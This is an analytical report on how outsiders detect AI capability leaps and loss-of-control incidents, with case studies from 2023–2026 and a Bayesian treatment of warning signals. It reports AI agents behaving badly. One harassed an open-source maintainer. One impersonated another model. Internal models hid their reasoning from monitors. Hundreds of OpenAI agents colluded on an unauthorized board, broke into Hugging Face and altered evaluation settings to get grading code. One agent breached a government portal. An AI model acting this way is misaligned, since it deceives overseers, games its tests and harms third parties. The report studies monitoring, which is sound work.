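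Their software searches for posts that mention AI and contain a word that either suggests scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) or expresses shock or alarm. Each post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removes clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores the rest from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot, and scheming or related behavior must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. The software then merges posts about the same event, and the researchers check the most widely shared cases by hand.

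| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer.

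To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. That is encouraging, but 52 posts is a small sample. Many of the reports also concern Claude itself, so routinely having another company's model score them would be a useful check.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion of scheming therefore can't easily explain the whole rise. Greater use of AI agents might explain it, since companies released several popular agent systems during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't know how many conversations went normally, so they can't calculate how often models misbehave.

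The observatory's later figures need similar care because June 2026 was a quiet month. It recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) put the near-doubling in its headline. The average was 10.0 incidents a day in February and March, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, an increase of only 13% over about five months. If METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, it grew about 2.6-fold in the same period, and someone using the incident count to follow capability would have missed most of that growth.

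The observatory looks for misbehavior, so this isn't a defect. A more capable model may misbehave less, and a weak one can lie. In one case, a user asked an agent running a Kimi model to start Claude Opus, and the agent failed, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. In another, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. That shows an agent can interfere with a booking system, but independent testers can measure such skills much more precisely. Because members of the public post the reports, nearly all of the reports also concern models that are already available.

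Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* adds that software developers posted most of the year's cases, and that most caused no significant harm. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August, though press accounts differ on whether that covers only 2026. The true number is probably much higher, because a case is counted only if a user notices the behavior, recognizes that it matters and is free to share it. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the incidents in the original study.

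The observatory could in principle detect an incident within minutes of a post, but it didn't publish July's figures until 28 August. It doesn't need permission from the developers it monitors, except for SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceXAI also owns X, so it could cut off the observatory's data.

### The Arcadia Impact study

A June 2026 study from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce looked for other ways to detect an AI system operating outside human control. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation, without naming them. They listed 12 observable traces, ranging from leaked passwords in public code to unusual procurement records, and gave priority to three methods:

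- Collecting transcripts from users, as the Loss of Control Observatory does.
- Searching internet address records, security certificates and hosting data for signs that an AI system is making unexpected connections or copying itself. This includes watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models.
- Comparing what an AI system tells its operators with what it has actually done, to find cases where it conceals the extent of its activities.

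Bollinger and colleagues say that none of these methods depends on cooperation from AI developers or national security agencies, but their own ratings cast doubt on this for the second method. They rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or copying as low without regulatory access, and the feasibility of monitoring traffic to model providers as medium. Most outsiders can't see that traffic, though cloud companies can. Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the most useful evidence is private, and that public sources alone aren't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

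The transcript method has the best record so far, with hundreds of documented incidents. But Shaffer Shane, who helped develop it, was the study's expert adviser, so the study's recommendation isn't fully independent. Bollinger and colleagues admit they haven't validated any of their frameworks against a real loss of control, because nobody had confirmed one. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the following month may give researchers a case to test them on.

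One of the 12 traces could reveal a new capability. The experts suggested looking for a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack as sophisticated as a government's but with a trivial goal. If an unknown intruder used several previously unknown software flaws just to get free storage, investigators might suspect an AI agent with unusual hacking ability. They would still have to rule out a talented human with odd priorities, and might never find out which developer had built the model.

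Other groups try to grade reported incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered warning levels. At Level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. It relied on reports from Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, of which only Hugging Face was reporting as a victim. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the models can do.

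### What insiders reveal

Insiders can describe models that the public has never used. The sources who spoke to Mills for the November 2026 Axios article said recent breakthroughs in areas including mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers. They also said that the strongest internal models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for human monitors. According to the article, however, internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

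The article's more than two dozen sources may not have made two dozen separate observations, because people at the same company see the same demonstrations and repeat the same rumors. Those who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Their claim that internal models are "far more powerful" comes without a test score, so it could describe a lead of three months or ten. The companies' replies in the article discussed safety and did not dispute that stronger models existed. Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

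Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly criticized the company, writing on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Because Coxon used a real name, others can check what job Coxon held and what someone in that job would have known. Resigning also makes it more likely that Coxon's concern was sincere. But the statement was a judgment about where the companies were heading and included no measurement of an internal model. Fortune (2026) also quotes another researcher, Marks, as saying that concern increases with seniority. A staff survey showing this would be useful, but Marks's comment is one person's impression.

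Such warnings are also hard to match to particular advances. Insiders had raised alarms in February. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who said researchers had "a lot of real concern" after the Hugging Face incident. If staff at fast-moving companies are worried most of the time, another worried employee gives a monitor little evidence of a new leap.

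Leaked documents can be much more specific. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left information about its Claude Mythos Preview model in an unsecured data cache. Bollinger and colleagues recount that outsiders learned of the model's existence, its capabilities and the company's internal risk assessment weeks before any official announcement. Anthropic's staff had probably begun using the model by then, since the company did not publish test results until a month after internal use started. Monitors also cannot rely on a company making such a mistake again.

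### Legal protection and the problem of proof

California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an anonymized annual summary of such reports.

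SB 53's whistleblower protections give limited help to anyone monitoring capability. A researcher who sees an internal model speed up the company's work may not have a job that the law covers, and faster research isn't necessarily a catastrophic danger. The law also doesn't protect someone who takes the information to a newspaper.

In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The protections can cover a person who goes to the press, but generally only if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Because the Act mostly doesn't cover internal models, an employee worried about one may have no breach to report.

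Employees may also fear losing money. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said departing staff could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public, but an employee who reveals technical secrets can still be sued. US trade-secret law makes an exception for confidentially reporting a suspected violation of law to a government official, but this again doesn't cover reporting a lawful leap in capability.

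Anonymity protects sources but makes their claims harder to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an unnamed employee ran the test or heard about it secondhand. A reporter who knows the source's identity can ask for documents and compare several accounts, though even genuine documents may describe an early version of a model or an unusually good result. An official who receives the same report would probably have to ask the company for the full test records.

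Outsiders can also judge a source by its specific predictions. If a source says in August that a company will release a model in September with a particular score, they will soon know whether the source was right. Mills's sources can't easily build a track record this way, because they described models that the companies may never release.

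## What monitors caught and missed, 2023–2026

Six events between 2023 and 2026 surprised governments, the public or both, and enough information has since become public to check who anticipated them. Two involved Chinese companies and four involved American ones. Where the first warning came after the event, the time between them counts as a delay rather than lead time.

### Huawei's 7-nanometer phone chip

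Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale on 29 August 2023 without identifying the main chip. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, removed the chip from a phone and examined its structure. Six days after the launch, it reported that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometer process. (The number refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer matches the size of any part.) The United States had introduced export controls in October 2022 to keep Chinese factories from making advanced chips at 14 to 16 nanometers or below. SMIC also makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, so the phone was evidence about Chinese AI as well.

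TechInsights didn't need permission from Huawei or SMIC for the teardown, but it couldn't start until the phone was on sale. The earlier signs were less conclusive. In July 2022, thirteen months before the launch, TechInsights found 7-nanometer circuits from SMIC in a Bitcoin mining chip. Mining chips are small and simple, so the finding didn't show whether SMIC could make a phone processor. Research firms later predicted, correctly, that Huawei would return to selling 5G phones by the end of 2023, using its own designs and SMIC's factories. Reuters reported their forecast in July 2023, seven weeks before the launch.

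American officials were cautious in public. A week after the launch, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the government needed more information about the chip before commenting. Two weeks after that, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was in China when the phone came out, told Congress there was no evidence that China could make 7-nanometer chips at scale.

Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, later told a House committee that the phone had revealed a blind spot in the American understanding of Chinese chipmaking. This seems a fair description of the public reaction, though it doesn't establish what the intelligence agencies knew. Raimondo's point about scale was also reasonable, since taking one phone apart proves that the process works but doesn't reveal the defect rate or the factory's capacity. Analysts still disagree about how many AI chips Huawei can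 make.

### DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek had been publishing its work for months when it released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Yet a week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion.

| Date | What DeepSeek made public | Time before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2, with open weights and a paper on how it cut the cost of training and running the model | 8 months |
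| 20 November 2024 | A preview version of R1 | 2 months |
| 26 December 2024 | V3, the model underlying R1, with open weights and a figure for its training cost | 25 days |

Specialists noticed DeepSeek early. SemiAnalysis wrote about V2 within days of its release. In November 2024 ChinaTalk published a translation of an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which mentioned the company's admirers in Silicon Valley. One of them was Jack Clark, who had co-written the 2021 proposal for government monitoring. An official who read either publication could have known well before January 2025 that DeepSeek was a serious developer.

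Fist argues that Washington was caught off guard, even though the research was public and everyone knew that DeepSeek relied on American chips, because the government had too few people who could read such papers and judge them quickly. Fist says the government's initial reaction therefore relied on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. Fist proposed a dedicated team, perhaps inside NIST, to predict the capabilities of unreleased foreign models from research papers, code and other indirect signs.

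The testimony came from an organization that campaigns for the new spending it argued for, and some of its evidence is thin. It contrasts the median federal scientist or engineer, who is over 45, with the many people in their twenties who are building leading models. Age is a poor measure of how many officials have worked on large models. But the main claim is consistent with the timing of CAISI's work. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1, even though anyone could have downloaded R1 on the first day.

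Lack of expertise probably wasn't the only reason. Part of the shock came from DeepSeek's free chatbot reaching the top of the app store rankings, which nobody could have predicted from a paper on training methods. R1 also came out on the day of President Trump's inauguration, when many of the officials who would normally have dealt with it were leaving or had just arrived.

It is also debatable how large the advance was. Fist puts DeepSeek's best work about eight months behind the leading American models and rejects the comparison with Sputnik. V3 performed roughly as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. On Fist's figures, training V3 took about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for three months, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed about 20,000 of the same chips for as long. Fist points out that rapid cost reduction is normal in AI, because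 the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold each year. That trend accounts for only part of the gap:

Expected saving over eight months = 4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5 times

Actual saving = 20,000 ÷ 2,000 = 10 times

DeepSeek therefore trained V3 for about a quarter of the cost implied by the trend, which put it about a year ahead on cost but eight months behind on capability. The factor of four is rough because the figure for Claude is an outside estimate. If Anthropic used half as much computing power as estimated, DeepSeek's unexplained advantage would fall to a factor of two. An analyst who had studied the V2 paper would have had good reason to expect an unusually cheap model, but probably could not have predicted the exact saving.

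The public record may also leave out a warning. The agencies' September 2026 advisory on distillation dates DeepSeek's alleged copying of American models to late 2024, but the agencies didn't say when they learned of it. If they knew at the time, some officials were less surprised than Fist's testimony suggests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was surprisingly good at hacking. That month it became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

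The public got its first specific warning of the model in March, when material leaked accidentally from Anthropic's unsecured data cache. People who read the leak knew about the model a few weeks before the announcement, but probably not before Anthropic's staff began using it. Anthropic's first briefing of US officials has no clear public date, so how much warning the officials had is unknown.

People who followed published tests had a vaguer warning. AISI had concluded by February that models' cyber skills were improving faster than it had thought. Readers could have expected a model to complete the 32-step attack fairly soon, but they had no reason to expect it specifically in April or from Anthropic.

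Governments took about two months to act formally. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in June the US Commerce Department put export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic responded by shutting off everyone's access to them. The Five Eyes agencies issued their joint warning about two weeks later. It was late as a warning about Mythos Preview, but it was mainly about future attacks, so it may have been early enough for the boards and executives it addressed.

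Officials also told Axios that China and Japan had narrowed the American lead further and faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. This is one of the few times anonymous officials have conceded that the agencies' estimates were wrong. Nobody has published the earlier estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether they were off by two months or two years.

The article's evidence that rivals had caught up is mixed. It notes that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, at about a fifth of the cost to run. Its Japanese example is Fugu Ultra, a Sakana AI system that passes work between publicly available models. Sakana says it can match Mythos. Even if it can, it relies partly on American models, so it doesn't show that a Japanese company could train a model as strong.

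In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 got less than half as far through a simulated attack as the most capable American models. This suggests that Axios was premature in concluding that the capabilities worrying the Five Eyes were already "loose, downloadable and impossible to recall." A model can rank close to the leaders on a general index and still be much worse at breaking into networks.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

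In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the public learned about that break-in before the June one.

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI reported that on 19 July five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

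Published capability measures would have given little warning of this. METR's time horizon, for example, doesn't measure whether hundreds of copies of a model will organize themselves when their operators think the copies can't communicate. A monitor would have needed to know how OpenAI ran its evaluations and what had gone wrong in earlier ones.

Hugging Face could find evidence of the intrusion in its own systems without asking OpenAI. But it couldn't see the message board or the agents' reasoning in its logs, and METR needed OpenAI's consent to study those. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face or OpenAI noticed the attack first. METR could explain the event much better than a victim could, but its account came about a month too late to give anyone advance warning.

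The Medicare breach took longer to come to light. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, the Australian government didn't hear of the June breach until September, between nine weeks and four months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable." If the people running the portal noticed anything unusual in June, they evidently didn't trace it to an AI agent.

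It is unclear when OpenAI found out about the breach. If its staff knew in June, the company withheld the news. If they discovered it months later while searching old records, OpenAI had failed to monitor its own agents properly, which is arguably worse. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A search of old records would be expected to turn up cases like these, but they don't establish when OpenAI learned of the breach.

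The delay may have mattered beyond Australia. A report in June that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government's computer system would have given Hugging Face and other companies whose systems these agents could reach a useful warning, and perhaps a few weeks to prepare. Nobody can say whether the warning would have prevented the July attack, since Hugging Face had no particular reason to think it was next.

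Existing laws might not have helped. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it mainly requires developers to report incidents involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk. A breach with minor direct effects would probably not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Australian government would not have looked there for news about Medicare.

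### The encryption warnings

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators and suppliers of America's most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One reason it gave was private disclosures by AI companies.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google begin telling US officials about unexpectedly fast progress |
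| 6 October | OpenAI publishes 372 mathematical results |
| October | Speculation about encryption begins to spread on X |
| 25 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that AI companies are holding back major results on breaking codes |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its public warning |
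| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they have found weaknesses |

VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer, so officials knew of the fast progress three to six months before the public did. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The lead time for the particular weaknesses is harder to determine because Anthropic and OpenAI are deliberately withholding the exact dates. They say they found these weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and reported them promptly. Officials may have had only a few weeks' notice of some of them.

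The government doesn't seem to have expected the summer's disclosures. In June, according to Matishak and Martin, President Trump had signed an order giving agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Officials who foresaw the disclosures would probably have set an earlier deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

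The agencies had months to prepare, but their public message was still muddled. On the same day that the NSA called for immediate action, a joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, because adversaries can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to exploit the weakness. But *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the NSA named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that Bitcoin's price plunged.

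### Could an outsider have worked it out?

Plenty of public evidence showed that AI had become extraordinarily good at mathematics. OpenAI's October release, eight weeks before the NSA's warning, included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called release day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. Within two months, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how quickly a computer could solve certain logic puzzles.

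Modern encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, a widely used method, is secure only as long as it is hard to split a very large number into its two prime factors. If AI models were solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, they might plausibly make progress on the problems behind encryption too.

None of the published results showed that they had. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis seems the most relevant, because a computer can factor a number by solving an equivalent logic puzzle, but the improvement was far too small to help. A common RSA key is the product of two primes of 1,024 binary digits each. Writing out their multiplication in the ordinary way involves 1,024 × 1,024 products of single digits, so the puzzle has more than a million unknowns. By standard estimates, the best existing attack on such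 a key takes about 2¹¹² operations. If a puzzle solver's running time is 2 raised to some fraction of the number of unknowns, that fraction would have to be below about 1/9,000 to beat the existing attack. More compact ways of writing the puzzle would help, but not nearly enough. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page tracking the rumors, cites MIT researchers who describe the new algorithms as only "slightly subexponential."

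Other results pointed the opposite way. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) described proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that one kind of calculation needs far more steps than another. Such proofs show that problems are hard, which is what a code-maker wants. From the autumn's papers, an analyst could reasonably have expected AI to strengthen some kinds of encryption and weaken others, without knowing which.

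Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, came closest to a public warning. On 25 November, a week before the NSA's statement, Aaronson predicted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that some of the algorithms AI was about to find would break encryption already in use. Aaronson was also "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources," that AI companies already had one or more major results of this kind.

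The warning mixed inference with inside information, and the two should be judged separately. Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) argued that it would take "astonishing good luck" for every current method to survive mathematicians as strong as the new models. This argument needed no source inside a company, and the December statements confirmed it, but it named no company, algorithm or date. Since Aaronson had already heard the rumors, there is no way to know whether the argument alone would have persuaded anyone.

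The inside information was accurate, but the specific result it referred to was Anthropic's work on lattices, as Aaronson explained on 30 November in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that this work is unrelated to the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning. Aaronson had also heard rumors of more dangerous discoveries but couldn't trace them to anyone with direct knowledge.

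An outsider inferred roughly the right thing, but late and only in general terms. Someone could have made the same argument eight weeks earlier, on 7 October, the day after OpenAI's release. It would have given a bank good reason to check how quickly it could replace its encryption, but not enough information to know what to replace.

### A false alarm and a real discovery

Most of the public speculation was about RSA, and it went beyond the evidence. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that social media users had falsely claimed RSA was broken. Elon Musk said he was hearing similar rumors "from a few people." On 30 November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were reviewing the claim. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) has a headline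 saying the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked," a much stronger claim than the article reports.

The German review suggests that at least one allied government didn't have the information companies had been giving Washington for months. German officials may have known and been unable to admit it, but an agency with a private briefing would have had less need to investigate a rumor from X. A warning that depends on a company's cooperation reaches only the governments the company chooses to tell, unless those governments pass it on.

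Anthropic's lattice papers, published the same day, showed how easily a real discovery can look like an emergency. One gives a faster way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. The other three support the security of such systems. The attack is quasi-polynomial, meaning its running time is *n* raised to some power of log *n*, where *n* is the problem size. This is a huge improvement over exponential time for very large problems, but it can still be impractically slow at the sizes used in practice. If *n* is 1,024, *n* raised to log *n* is 2¹⁰⁰, and *n* raised to the square of log *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (taking logarithms to base 2). Martin reports that the new attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 2²⁶⁶), and it would also need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

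Word of the lattice result leaked through the people Anthropic had briefed. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but anyone can check a guess against it, so Hoskinson could later prove having known the title. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. DeBono learned the title without Anthropic's permission, but only slightly before the company announced it.

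America 2.0 took a stricter approach to the rumors. On 29 November it rated the evidence that RSA had been broken as low. It said only checkable evidence would change the rating, such as a published method, a working demonstration, a company's confirmation or an official warning about RSA. Three days later the NSA announced that AI had weakened some encryption in current use, without naming RSA. The tracker's rating was sensible for the question it had asked, and it avoided a false alarm. But its rules also made an early warning impossible, because a company that keeps its discovery secret produces none of the evidence on the list.

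The rumor was partly right. AI companies were hiding important results about encryption, but apparently not an attack on RSA. By early December nobody had publicly confirmed one, and the NSA's guidance still allowed longer RSA keys as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if RSA had been completely broken.

### The record so far

| Event | First to notice outside the project | Channel | Lead time | Independent? |
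|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's phone chip, August 2023 | Research firms, then TechInsights | Industry forecasts; teardown | 7 weeks for the forecast; the teardown came 6 days after launch | Yes |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | SemiAnalysis and other specialists | Published papers and open weights | 8 months | Mostly; DeepSeek chose to publish |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finders of the leaked documents | Unsecured data cache | A few weeks before the announcement; probably none before internal use | Yes, by accident |
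| Medicare breach, June 2026 | Apparently nobody | Belated disclosure | None; the government learned 2 to 4 months later | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Unclear; possibly Hugging Face | Victim's records; METR's investigation | None | Partly |
| Encryption weaknesses, officials | NSA and CAISI | Private disclosures by companies | 3 to 6 months for the general progress; unknown for the particular weaknesses | No |
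| Encryption weaknesses, public | Aaronson | Inference, sources and rumor | 1 week | Partly |

Independent monitors had their two longest lead times on Chinese companies, even though Chinese data centers are hard to measure. This is probably because Huawei sold its chip in a phone and DeepSeek published its methods. In the American cases, the important evidence was inside a company, and outsiders got it when the company told them, lost control of a document or lost control of its agents. If DeepSeek stops publishing, its next advance could be as hard to see as an internal model at OpenAI.

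The table shouldn't be used to calculate how often monitors succeed, since these cases are well known partly because they surprised people. A successful warning may get no press coverage. Suppose that 40 real leaps occur and monitors give useful warnings of 30. If the press covers all 10 misses but only 2 successes, the public record will contain 12 cases, and monitors will appear to have succeeded in 17% of them instead of 75%.

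Some successes are easy to overlook for this reason. CAISI and AISI published their preliminary results on Kimi K3 before its weights were due out. That was a big improvement on CAISI's DeepSeek report, which came eight months after R1, but K3 performed about as expected and didn't cause a stock market crash. Outsiders also found the extra turbines at Memphis and caught the false start at Ajman, but neither finding became famous as an intelligence success.

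Classified warnings are also missing from the public record. An agency may have told the White House about SMIC's process in 2022 or about DeepSeek in 2024, and the documents could stay secret for decades. Officials who say they were surprised may not have been on the distribution list, and those who say otherwise can seldom prove it.

Other omissions make monitors look better than they are. If a company makes a major advance, uses it internally and never tells anyone, that miss won't appear in any table. The Medicare breach nearly went unrecorded too, since the Australian government apparently learned of it only because of a late disclosure. There may be other incidents that no company has noticed or reported.

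Forecasters also look more accurate in hindsight, because after almost any surprise somebody can find an article that predicted it. The research firms Reuters cited were right about Huawei, but judging them fairly would require all their forecasts from that year, including those for phones that never appeared. The same applies to Aaronson's sources and the anonymous accounts on X. Very few people keep such records, and the forecasters who did, such as those Todd scored, mostly found they had underestimated AI.

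## Turning separate signals into a warning

Within three months, a developer might stop publishing on one topic, rent extra computing power and lose two senior researchers. Each event has innocent explanations, and none on its own would justify telling a minister that the company has secretly made a major advance. An analyst has to judge what the events mean together, then get that judgment to someone who can use it in time.

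### What two weak signals are worth

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of making a hidden jump in capability in any given quarter. An indicator appears in 60% of the quarters with a jump and in 10% of those without one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The odds formula used for the physicists who stopped publishing also applies here. The indicator is six times as likely to appear when there has been a jump as when there hasn't, so each independent signal multiplies the odds of a jump by six. The indicator is absent in 40% of quarters with a jump and 90% of quarters without one, so its absence multiplies the odds by 4/9.

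| What the analyst sees | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|
| No information yet | 2% |
| One signal | 11% |
| One signal, while a second indicator stays quiet | 5% |
| Two independent signals | 42% |
| Three independent signals | 82% |

Only 11% of the indicator's alarms are correct, even though it catches most jumps, because jumps are rare. In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 jumps, and the indicator would catch 12. It would also appear in 98 of the 980 quiet quarters, so 98 of its 110 alarms would be false. An analyst who waited for two signals would raise about 10 false alarms but catch only 7 of the 20 jumps.

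Reducing false alarms improves the indicator more than catching extra jumps does. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 5%, one signal would mean a 20% chance of a jump. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% instead would bring that chance to only 16%.

Two reports that come from the same source count as one, so the chance stays at 11%. In many cases, the sources overlap only partly. Suppose two think tanks rely partly on the same estimate of a company's chip purchases, and the second agrees with the first 80% of the time when the first is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The second signal then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the chance rises to 16% instead of 42%. Germany's November 2026 review of the encryption rumors was a response to them, so treating it as a second sign would count the rumors twice.

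Analysts can also fool themselves by watching many indicators and reporting only the ones that appeared. With ten independent indicators of this quality, two or more will appear in about 26% of quarters without a jump. If exactly two appear, the eight that did not appear outweigh them, and the chance of a jump falls to about 0.1%. Someone told only about the two that appeared would estimate 42%. Bollinger and colleagues recommend Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations instead of collecting support for one.

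The largest uncertainty is still the prior chance of a jump. Two independent signals raise the chance to 15% if the prior is 0.5%, and to 80% if it is 10%. Even nuclear experts have to guess at such figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a 5% chance each year of a secret attempt to build a bomb, by giving ten candidates 0.5% each. It defends the 5% partly on the grounds that this fits the International Atomic Energy Agency's detection rate of about 90%. If a detector with that rate also went off in 10% of the years without an attempt, about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Nobody has measured a detection rate for hidden jumps in AI.

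### Slow buildings and fast software

| Change | How long it takes | First sign outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| New data center | Usually 18 to 30 months | Permits and cleared land, often a year or more ahead |
| New chips in an existing building | About a quarter after sale, on Epoch AI's assumption | The seller's quarterly accounts |
| New public model | Months of training and testing | Benchmark scores, from the day of release |
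| Better software in an existing data center | Unknown; possibly weeks | Perhaps none until a release, leak or incident |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why the last row worries people who want governments to be able to restrain AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards can take only a few. If the model could do AI research, copies of it could keep finding better methods without the developer building anything.

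Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over six months, a developer with 100,000 chips would gain as much from this as from adding 73,000 chips at the low rate, or 675,000 at the high one.

The developer might move chips from serving customers to running its automated researchers. Customers could then notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but an ordinary chip shortage would look the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that no real-time indicators would give early warning of rapid gains. Many of the most informative signs, such as how many experiments a company runs and how much of its code AI writes, are proprietary.

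A large gain would plausibly still need visible computing power, because researchers have to test a new training method by training something, and the most important tests may be large. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in capabilities, even though companies were handing AI a growing share of their research. Limited access to chips could explain this, but it could also be that AI was not yet good enough at research to make much difference.

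Even if the argument is right, it is more useful for identifying who could make a jump than for predicting when. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have access to enormous data centers, so the presence of those buildings gives outsiders no reason to raise the alarm in March instead of June. The argument provides stronger grounds for ruling out a prolonged jump. If each improvement needed more chips than the last, rapid early progress would slow until the developer expanded its data centers, and outsiders could watch the construction.

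### Can states deter what they can't see?

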